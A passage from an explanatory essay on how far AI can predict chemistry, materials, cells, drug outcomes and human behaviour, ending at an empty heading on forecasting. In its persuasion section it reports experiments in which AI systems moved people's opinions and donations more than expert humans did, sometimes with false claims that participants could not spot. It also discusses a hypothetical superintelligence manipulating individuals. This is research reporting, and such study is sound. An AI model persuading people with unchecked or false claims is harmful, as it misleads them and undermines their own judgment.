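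The FeMo-cofactor, the metal cluster with which some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is a common test case. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows about 10³⁵ arrangements. It has been a standard target for quantum computers because many thought it was beyond ordinary ones. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate the model's ground-state energy with an uncertainty of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which chemists call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold.

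They succeeded by noticing that the hard part was ranking many competing states, each fairly simple. They ran hundreds of calculations that needed little compute to find the most promising states, then applied more demanding methods only to those. The final energy estimate depends on extrapolation. The lowest energy that one of their main methods reached directly was almost 9 kcal/mol higher. The model also leaves out much of the surrounding protein. Even so, human researchers found a much better approximation for a problem with a reputation for being intractable, as the physicist's critics expected an AI to do.

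*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of using quantum and ordinary computers for seven difficult molecular systems. Even if a full-scale quantum computer cost only $7,000 an hour, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of them. The cheaper option for the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, depends on which ordinary method one uses and how one extrapolates its results.

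### Learned functionals and wavefunctions

The physicist doubted that machine learning would change the situation, and said a former supervisor considered it "almost entirely overhyped". In this view, learned models mostly speed up DFT and cannot be more accurate than their DFT training data. The physicist allowed that work on the exchange–correlation functional might improve accuracy, and the clearest progress has come in that area.

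Microsoft's Skala, which Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, is a neural network that computes the functional as

E_xc = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with each of the two spins, and C is a known constant. With f fixed at 1, this is the exchange part of LDA. Skala instead calculates f at each point from the density there, how steeply it changes and the electrons' kinetic energy, and also from conditions elsewhere around the same atom. Including those other places halved the error. The network has only 385,217 parameters, and its cost still grows as N³.

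Luise and colleagues tested Skala on a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after removing the matching molecules from its training data.

| Functional | Growth in computing time | Weighted average error (kcal/mol) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B3LYP, long a favourite of chemists | N⁴ | 6.38 |
| Best earlier functional with N³ growth | N³ | 5.56 |
| ωB97M-V, the best of the widely used N⁴ functionals | N⁴ | 3.23 |
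| Skala | N³ | 2.80 |

Skala's average error was 1.23 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. It performed especially poorly on some problems, such as comparing different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, where its error was 8.16 kcal/mol, compared with 2.40 for B3LYP. An outside assessment, *Consistent GMTKN55 and molecular-crystal accuracy using minimally empirical DFT with XDM(Z) dispersion* (2026), weighted the same tests differently and also rated Skala's results highly.

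Skala could become more accurate than DFT because it was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from slower, more accurate methods that solve for the wavefunction of small molecules. No laboratory had to measure these differences, so an AI could in principle produce more by computation alone. But the slower methods also fail sometimes. Koh and colleagues found that published reference energies for two models of the enzyme P450 were too high by at least 20 and 14 kcal/mol. The program that produced them can settle into the wrong state and still pass its usual checks.

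The physicist asked about solids, but Skala was trained only on molecules and atoms. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, applied it to crystals without retraining it. For 13 forms of ice, its average error in the energy that holds the crystal together was about 0.3 kcal/mol. For the band gaps of 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 eV, much lower than for other N³ functionals and about the same as for N⁴ functionals, which need more computing. An error of 0.43 eV is still about 40% of silicon's gap and 8% of diamond's. Skala also placed the atoms in its test crystals too close together. This approach is therefore still far from the 1% target, although the error per unit of computing has fallen considerably.

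Solids are harder to learn because accurate reference data for them are scarce and their chemistry is more varied. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, therefore computed their own data for metals and metal surfaces. They tested the resulting functional, CIDER26SS, on a long-standing failure of standard functionals, which predict that carbon monoxide settles in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, although in experiments it sits on top of the atoms. CIDER26SS predicted the right place even when trained without any data on solid platinum or its surfaces. Errors in functionals matter to industry, since the predicted rate at which a catalyst makes ammonia can differ a hundredfold between functionals.

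Learned force models fit the physicist's description better. They predict the forces on atoms directly from the atoms' positions, which is fast enough to simulate far larger samples than DFT can. Most are trained on DFT calculations, and Luise and colleagues note that they inherit DFT's errors. They also do not model electrons, so they cannot predict a band gap.

Neural wavefunctions use neither DFT nor training data. A network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the wavefunction's value there, so a computer can calculate the values it needs from perhaps a million parameters instead of storing all 10⁸⁴ numbers. The program samples positions at random, estimates the energy and adjusts the parameters to lower it. No state has less energy than the true ground state, so lowering the energy always brings it closer to the true value. Google DeepMind's FermiNet, from 2020, is a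 well-known example. The computing time per adjustment grows roughly as N⁴, and a calculation takes a great many adjustments, so the method is most useful for small systems and for checking faster methods.

### Learning from measured examples

A learned model can also use measurements of real materials. Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* that such measurements can make a computationally hard problem manageable. The problem involves a family of materials described by m adjustable quantities x, such as the strengths of the interactions between particles. An experimenter picks values of x at random and measures the ground state for each. A computer must then predict the properties of the ground state at untested values of x.

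The measurements are simple. For each particle, the experimenter picks one of three directions at random and records whether its spin points along or against it. A single round says little about one material, but the computer combines rounds from many:

prediction at x = average over the examples of κ(x, example) × measured result

The weight κ depends on how the example's settings compare with x. The method works if the properties change smoothly with x. Huang and colleagues prove that they do when every material in the family has a spectral gap of at least a fixed size. The number of examples needed then grows only polynomially with m, and the computing time grows polynomially with m and in proportion to the number of particles.

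They also prove that no fast algorithm can do the same for every such family without data, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The measurements supply answers that would otherwise take too long to compute. A quantity can therefore be predictable even when it is provably hard to compute. Experiments are still needed, but one set can stand in for many others.

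The guarantee covers average error, so some predictions may be bad, and it applies only to properties that involve a few particles at a time. The number of examples needed is about m^(c/ε), where m is the number of adjustable quantities, ε is the permitted error and c is an unknown constant. If c were 1, ten adjustable quantities would need 100,000 examples for an error of 0.2 and ten billion for 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about the materials.

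### Making the predicted materials

Screening by computer saves experiments only if the predicted materials turn out to exist. In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million candidate crystals. It rated about 380,000 of them as stable, meaning that, according to DFT, they would not lower their energy by turning into other known compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

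On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from the A-Lab, where software chooses recipes and robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which two metals share the same sites at random, whereas the calculations had assumed that each metal had its own sites. The A-Lab's leaders accepted that people could analyse the data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of automated synthesis.

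This mistake is easy to make because the stability calculations are for absolute zero, but the powders react in a furnace. If two metals share sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, or about 0.08 eV at 1,000 °C. Differences of that size often determine which compounds count as stable. Omitting the effect of disorder was therefore enough to make the prediction wrong, even if the DFT energies were accurate.

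A later system had a similar problem. In January 2025, Microsoft published MatterGen, which proposes crystals with requested properties. The team asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, a good result for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued soon afterwards that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that this compound was in MatterGen's training data. Both cases suggest that proposing candidates is now much easier than establishing what a laboratory has made.

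The physicist raised a related difficulty that better approximations would not solve. Knowing that a material is silicon is not enough to determine its band gap, which also depends on the temperature, the pressure, and whether the atoms form a regular crystal. Disordered silicon has a gap of about 1.7 eV, compared with 1.1 eV for crystalline silicon.

Impurities matter even more for some properties. Pure silicon at room temperature has about 10¹⁰ free electrons per cubic centimetre. If one atom in a million is phosphorus, it has about 5 × 10¹⁶, so it conducts electricity more than a million times better, although its band gap barely changes. Physicists can calculate this effect by hand, but only after someone has measured how much phosphorus the silicon contains.

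## Living cells, drugs and missing measurements

Missing measurements limit simulations of living cells more than chaos and computational complexity do. The reactions in a cell follow ordinary chemistry, and a small computer can already simulate a very simple cell. But for most cells, biologists don't know what all the parts do, how fast they react or how many of each are present. Calculating how well a piece of silicon conducts requires measuring the phosphorus in it. Simulating a human cell would require many thousands of such measurements, and nobody has made most of them.

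### Simulating the simplest cell

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the bacterium JCVI-syn3A by removing genes until it had little more than those it needs to grow and divide. Of its 493 genes, 452 code for proteins, compared with about 20,000 in a human. Technology Networks' *Living Cell Simulated at Nanoscale Resolution* describes how a team led by the chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten simulated the cell's whole life cycle in three dimensions. The simulated cell takes in nutrients, makes RNA and proteins, copies its DNA, grows and divides.

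The simulation tracks molecules, not atoms, and it treats different molecules in different ways, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists create the most detailed digital simulation of life ever attempted*. Ordinary rate equations are enough for substances present in large numbers. The standard one for an enzyme is

v = kES / (K + S)

where v is the number of molecules converted per second, E is the number of enzyme molecules and S is the concentration of the substance they act on. The constant k is the top speed of one enzyme molecule, and K is the concentration at which it works at half that speed. With 100 enzyme molecules, a k of 10 per second and S equal to K, the cell converts 500 molecules per second. If k is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. A computer could in principle calculate k from the enzyme's atoms, but reaction rates are very sensitive to small errors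 in such calculations, so modellers prefer measured values.

A cell may contain only one or two copies of a particular RNA molecule, so an average is not much use. The computer draws random numbers instead. If such a molecule lasts two minutes on average, it has a 1 in 120 chance of breaking down in the next second. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* models the DNA as a flexible chain jostled by thermal motion, with one bead for every ten base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), or about 54,000 beads for one chromosome.

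Simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times longer than the cell takes. An experimenter could measure how fast the bacterium divides in an afternoon by growing some. But the simulation gives hundreds of quantities at once, many of which would each take a separate experiment to measure.

In repeated runs from slightly different starting conditions, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, according to R&D World's *Scientists simulate the entire life cycle of a minimal cell in 3D*. This is a good match but not a blind prediction, because years of measurements of the same bacterium had guided the model. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* and *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms* describe several of these measurements.

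| What the modellers needed | How biologists measured it |
| --- | --- |
| Which genes the cell cannot live without | Disabling genes and seeing which cells survive |
| How much of each protein it contains | Chemical analysis, which detected 428 proteins |
| The cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, which make proteins | Three-dimensional electron images of frozen cells |
| How the chromosome is folded | Recording which stretches of DNA touch |
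| How far DNA copying has got, and whether the cell divides evenly | Further experiments for the latest simulation |

The functions of some proteins were still unclear, even though this is the best-understood cell of its kind and has only about a fortieth as many protein-coding genes as a human. *Kinetic Modeling* lists 91 such proteins. A simulation can include the right amount of each one, but not what it does. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that a later model still had 30 genes that the cell needs for unknown reasons. Researchers have since used related sequences and predicted protein structures to assign likely functions to all 452 protein-coding genes.

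### Learning how cells respond

Since nobody can write down the rates for a human cell, many researchers train neural networks to predict its behaviour directly. Most of the training data come from experiments that turn one gene down or up in thousands of cells and then count the RNA from every other gene. The network has to predict the result for a gene that those experiments did not alter or a type of cell that they did not use.

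Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with some very simple methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks trained on general data from millions of cells. For two genes changed together, one simple method just combines the separate effects. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the method predicts a sixfold rise. For a gene that was never changed in the training data, a linear method predicts

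x = GWp + b

as *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* sets out. Here x is the predicted activity of every gene, p is a list of numbers that describes the changed gene, G describes the measured genes in the same way, and b is the average activity. The computer fits the table W to the training data. None of the seven networks did better than these methods. The first method assumes that genes never interact, so the networks had apparently learned little about how they do.

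The average is hard to beat because many changes disturb a cell in similar ways. *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, found that predicting the average response for every gene worked about as well as three established models. But this method can't help a biologist choose which of two genes to target, because it gives the same answer for both. The networks may do better on other measures of accuracy, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a recent review, describes the question as open.

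The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has run a public test called the Virtual Cell Challenge each year since 2025. In the first, teams received examples of the effects of turning down some genes in human stem cells and had to predict the effect of turning down other genes in the same cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive methods, and that almost every model had a higher average error across all genes than those methods did.

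The 2026 contest was harder because teams saw only the undisturbed state of six new cell lines (families of cells that grow in the laboratory), three for practice and three for the final (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Predictions made this way would be more useful to biologists, because many cells in the body are difficult or impossible to experiment on.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won the competition with a combined score of 0.440, while the next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335. The leading teams whose methods are known all started from experiments on other cells and adjusted the results for the new cells. They could do this because other laboratories had already turned down at least 277 of the 300 test genes in some other cell line. Illumina also had its own data from more than 200 cell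 lines, which may explain its lead, though it used a new algorithm too. Second place went to two independent researchers who spent much of their effort making 222 published datasets comparable.

Arc analyzed the ten best models on the practice cells and found that their predictions were too similar across cell lines. When the same gene was turned down in different lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically altered 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what you could learn by looking up the measured result in another cell line.

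CellGemma, a language model released in December 2026, did better against the averages. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained it at Google DeepMind on records of gene activity from 564 million cells. It predicts how a particular cell's response differs from the average, rather than the whole response. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so Wang and colleagues scored each model by how much of the repeatable signal it recovered. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49%, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. CellGemma still misses half of the signal, but its result supersedes the 2025 finding that such networks add nothing.

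The team also used CellGemma to choose an experiment. Some thyroid cancer cells have too little of the protein GPNMB on their surface for engineered immune cells to recognise them. CellGemma ran more than a million virtual trials, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 compounds, to look for ways to raise the protein. The researchers then tested five compounds. *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026) reports that one of them raised the protein in all three cell lines and helped the immune cells kill the cancer in two. These tests used laboratory cells, not patients. It is hard to say how many experiments the model saved without knowing how often five compounds chosen by an experienced biologist would have worked.

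No laboratory could measure every combination, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. At 1,000 cells per pair, testing them all in one cell type would take 200 billion cells, about 200 times the number Illumina plans for its "Billion Cell Atlas". Models therefore have to generalise from a small sample, and many of the people building them think it is still much too small. Biohub (2026) said in April that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. By October, it and its partners had put together $1.8 billion for data, computing and new instruments, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

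Even with more RNA data, some important measurements would still be missing. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, from Turbine, a company that builds cell simulations, calls RNA readings "only a fingerprint" of a cell's internal state. A drug developer needs to know whether a patient will recover, and a cell's RNA is only indirect evidence of that.

### A drug designed with AI

The drug rentosertib is a well-documented example of how long the remaining steps take. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, wanted to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its software identified the protein TNIK as a target and proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules before choosing one, whereas a conventional project might make hundreds or thousands.

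| Stage | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| From choosing the target to choosing the molecule | 18 months |
| From choosing the molecule to the first dose in a person (November 2021) | 9 months |
| From the first dose to published phase 2a results (June 2025) | 3 years 7 months |

If the design stage had taken no time, the results would have taken about a quarter less time to arrive. Little of the remaining time was spent waiting for the drug to act, because each patient in the phase 2a trial took it for only 12 weeks. Developers also had to run the earlier safety trials, get approvals, recruit patients and analyse the data. Some of this work could go faster without better predictions of biology. Phase 3 trials for this disease are harder to shorten, since they usually measure lung capacity over a full year.

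The trial had 71 patients and was mainly a test of safety. Among the 18 on the highest dose, the amount of air a patient could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml, while among the 17 on a placebo it fell by 20 ml. The difference is roughly 119 ml, give or take 130 ml, based on the published margins of error. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small to establish that.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported how AI-discovered drugs had fared in trials through 2023. The trade association BIO had earlier compiled success rates for drugs in general from 2011 to 2020.

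| | Succeeded in phase 1 | Succeeded in phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-discovered drugs | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Drugs in general | 52% of 4,414 | 29% of 4,933 |

Among drugs in general, 58% of 1,928 succeeded in phase 3. The comparison is loose because the AI group also includes older drugs that software matched to a new disease. The difference in phase 1 is probably too large to be due to chance. In phase 2, four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs may be no better than others at that stage.

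A difference between the phases would make sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug, which depends heavily on its chemistry, and chemists have large datasets that a model can learn from. But even there, Inductive (2026) calls data "the bottleneck", because each measurement can take weeks or months of expert work. The company sells access to models built on such data, and its model came first among more than 270 entrants at predicting whether compounds block the enzymes that break down medicines. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and often nobody knows that beforehand. Wang and colleagues write that more than 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, often because the chosen mechanism does not change the disease.

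Two later results fit this explanation, though two cases prove little. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in phase 3. An approved psoriasis drug already targeted the same protein, so earlier trials had shown that blocking it works. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, which its founders had chosen using software that analyses images of cells. Early signs that it helped patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain had disappeared in longer follow-up.

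### Laboratories run by AI

Even if experiments remain necessary, an AI could make them faster or choose them better. In 2025 Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois reported a system that redesigns enzymes with little human help. A language model trained on protein sequences proposes the first mutations, robots make and test the altered enzymes, and a second model learns from the results and proposes the next round. In four rounds over four weeks, the system raised the activity of phytase, an enzyme used in animal feed, 26-fold at neutral pH. It tested fewer than 500 variants. An enzyme of 400 amino acids has 7,600 possible single mutations and about 29 million possible pairs of mutations, so the models ruled out nearly all candidates without a test. The system still needed measurements after every round because its starting predictions weren't good enough to identify the best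 variant.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied more on running many tests. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, had lowered the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40% compared with the best published method. The model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. People still prepared the chemicals and supervised the equipment, and the result applied to one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

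Both systems repeated a standard test that robots do well. The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials showed how much harder the work becomes when someone has to interpret an unfamiliar result. Physical handling is also difficult for robots. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology depends on fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that robots "aren't really close" to doing them (Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic, which opened a biology laboratory in 2026, is developing equipment that AI agents can operate safely. For now, people do all the laboratory work there, according to the company's statement in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

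### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biologists may have already collected some of the missing facts without noticing them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports one such find, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's biologists had asked its AI model, Claude, to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic says the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months.

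Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before the announcement. His group had used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

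Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He suggested that his material might have entered Claude's training data, but thought it more likely that the company's scientists had contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot access them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

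The dispute matters a great deal for credit and for whether scientists will trust AI companies with unpublished work. It also affects how independently Claude can be said to have made the find, since the search would have been much easier if Claude had learned of the enzymes in training or from a leading question. But on either account, the pattern was in existing data, where people or machines could find it without a new experiment.

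The data did not show what the enzymes do. Anthropic's scientists have begun testing them in the laboratory but do not yet know their function, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Dario Amodei wrote that the company suspects a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. Confirming or ruling out that mechanism will require laboratory experiments, which will probably take much longer than 21 hours.

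## Human behaviour, persuasion and forecasting

A person may be even harder to predict than a cell, because what someone does next depends on billions of neurons whose exact state nobody can measure. Heninger and Johnson think chaos makes part of this difficulty permanent. On their wiki page for AI Impacts, they claim that where a brain's activity is chaotic, even a physically perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't manipulate someone by testing remarks on a simulation of them until one worked. They infer that people are probably harder to manipulate than some writers on AI fear.

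### Chaos in neurons

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in the nervous system, starting with single cells. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. Depending on the conditions, the voltage in their model stays steady, oscillates regularly or varies chaotically. Experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour, though some used electrical or chemical conditions far from those in a living squid. In a group of linked neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

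The retina can become chaotic in the same way as the logistic map. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds identically to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic, and people say the light flickers. More recent recordings, in *Focal thalamic infrared neural stimulation propagates dynamical transformations in auditory cortex*, show signs of chaos in some neurons that process sound.

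The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. An EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, is chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal EEG activity is chaotic or just noisy. *Modeling Brain Resonance Phenomena Using a Neural Mass Model* explains that each recording adds up the activity of 100,000 to a billion neurons, which makes chaos and noise hard to tell apart.

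An error's doubling time is shorter than the prediction horizon. If someone knew a brain's state to one part in a million, the error would need about 20 doublings to reach full size. That takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. A horizon of about a second is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

The argument is weakest in its step from neurons to behaviour. According to *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*, moving a single spike (the brief pulse with which a neuron signals) noticeably changes the timing of later spikes in the cortex. But someone who knows the capital of France will answer "Paris" whatever the exact timing of their spikes. Michael London and colleagues, who measured this sensitivity in rats in 2010, concluded that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates, because precise spike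 timing would be too unreliable. If they are right, much of the chaos has little effect on what a person does.

Heninger and Johnson accept that people are often predictable. They suggest that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or that the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which may work better than a detailed simulation because their brains are built alike. Heninger and Johnson could not establish that chaos connects every scale from atoms to behaviour. If activity averages out at some scale in between, the main remaining uncertainty comes from a person's surroundings, which someone else can influence. Heninger and Johnson note that they had not looked at how well the most effective human brainwashing works, which would be an obvious check.

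### Persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

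| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. This raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 human persuaders was convincingly better than the AI average.

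The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making false claims.

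In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The fundraisers worked for a canvassing firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not carry over to conversations with friends, face-to-face meetings or people who would close the window after one message.

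### Influence without simulation

None of these AI systems simulated anyone's brain. In the attitude experiments, they all had the same basic instruction to persuade by providing information. This works if people tend to shift towards a position when they hear many facts in its favour, even if nobody can predict how a particular person will respond.

Averages also become easier to predict as the audience grows. Suppose a conversation raises agreement by 13 points on average, and individual changes typically differ from that by 25 points. A forecast for one person is then nearly useless, but for 10,000 people chance moves the average by only about 25/√10,000, or 0.25 points. A political campaign needs to predict only the average, not each voter's thoughts.

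A conversation adds feedback. If the listener objects that a policy costs too much, the next message can deal with the cost. An opinion about housing policy changes slowly enough that a correction every minute or two is sufficient, just as one measurement per bounce was enough for the pinball. An earlier experiment from the same research programme, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), found that a conversation with an AI was 40 to 50% more persuasive than a fixed message. Tailoring the arguments to what the AI knew about the listener added less than one point.

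So chaos in the brain rules out a method of manipulation that successful persuaders don't use. Heninger and Johnson's conclusion is better supported when applied to a more extreme fear, that an AI could find words to make a particular person do a particular thing. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but about half of the opponents still did not support the policy after talking to the AI.

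### Predicting one life

A parole board or a social worker needs a prediction about one person, often years ahead, rather than an average. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well anyone can make such predictions. They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand American children since birth. In a public contest, 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

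The contest scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

so a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error √0.8, or 0.89, times as large as guessing the average does, an improvement of only 11%. For an R² of 0.05, the improvement is 2.5%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus the same outcome (or something close to it) at age 9.

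The contest could not show why the predictions were so poor. The expected squared error of a prediction has two parts:

error = variation among people with identical records + error in what the model has learned

Better methods and more families reduce only the second part. The first includes facts that the survey missed, such as a helpful neighbour, and events that had not happened yet, such as a car accident at age 12 for a child surveyed at age 9. Ian Lundberg and colleagues used this division in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), for which they interviewed 40 of the families at length. They concluded that researchers should expect poor predictions for many life outcomes, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

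In late 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published a study that used much more data, training a transformer on detailed health and employment records from millions of Danes. In a test group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, the model correctly predicted whether a person would die about 78% of the time. That is far better than the 50% expected from guessing, but death in middle age depends heavily on age and existing illness, so it may be easier to predict than school grades.

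Neither study separates the effects of missing data from those of chance, since nobody can rerun the same life to see whether the outcome changes. A more powerful AI would reduce the learning error and might extract more from records such as letters or medical notes, but it could not recover information that nobody recorded.

Organisations that predict individual behaviour have also been slow to adopt new methods. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes about 50 uses of such predictions in areas including criminal justice and insurance. Most still rely on simple statistical models from decades ago. One reason is that a complex model can fail in ways its developers don't notice. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases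 in actual use. It had done well in its developer's tests partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

### Forecasting world events

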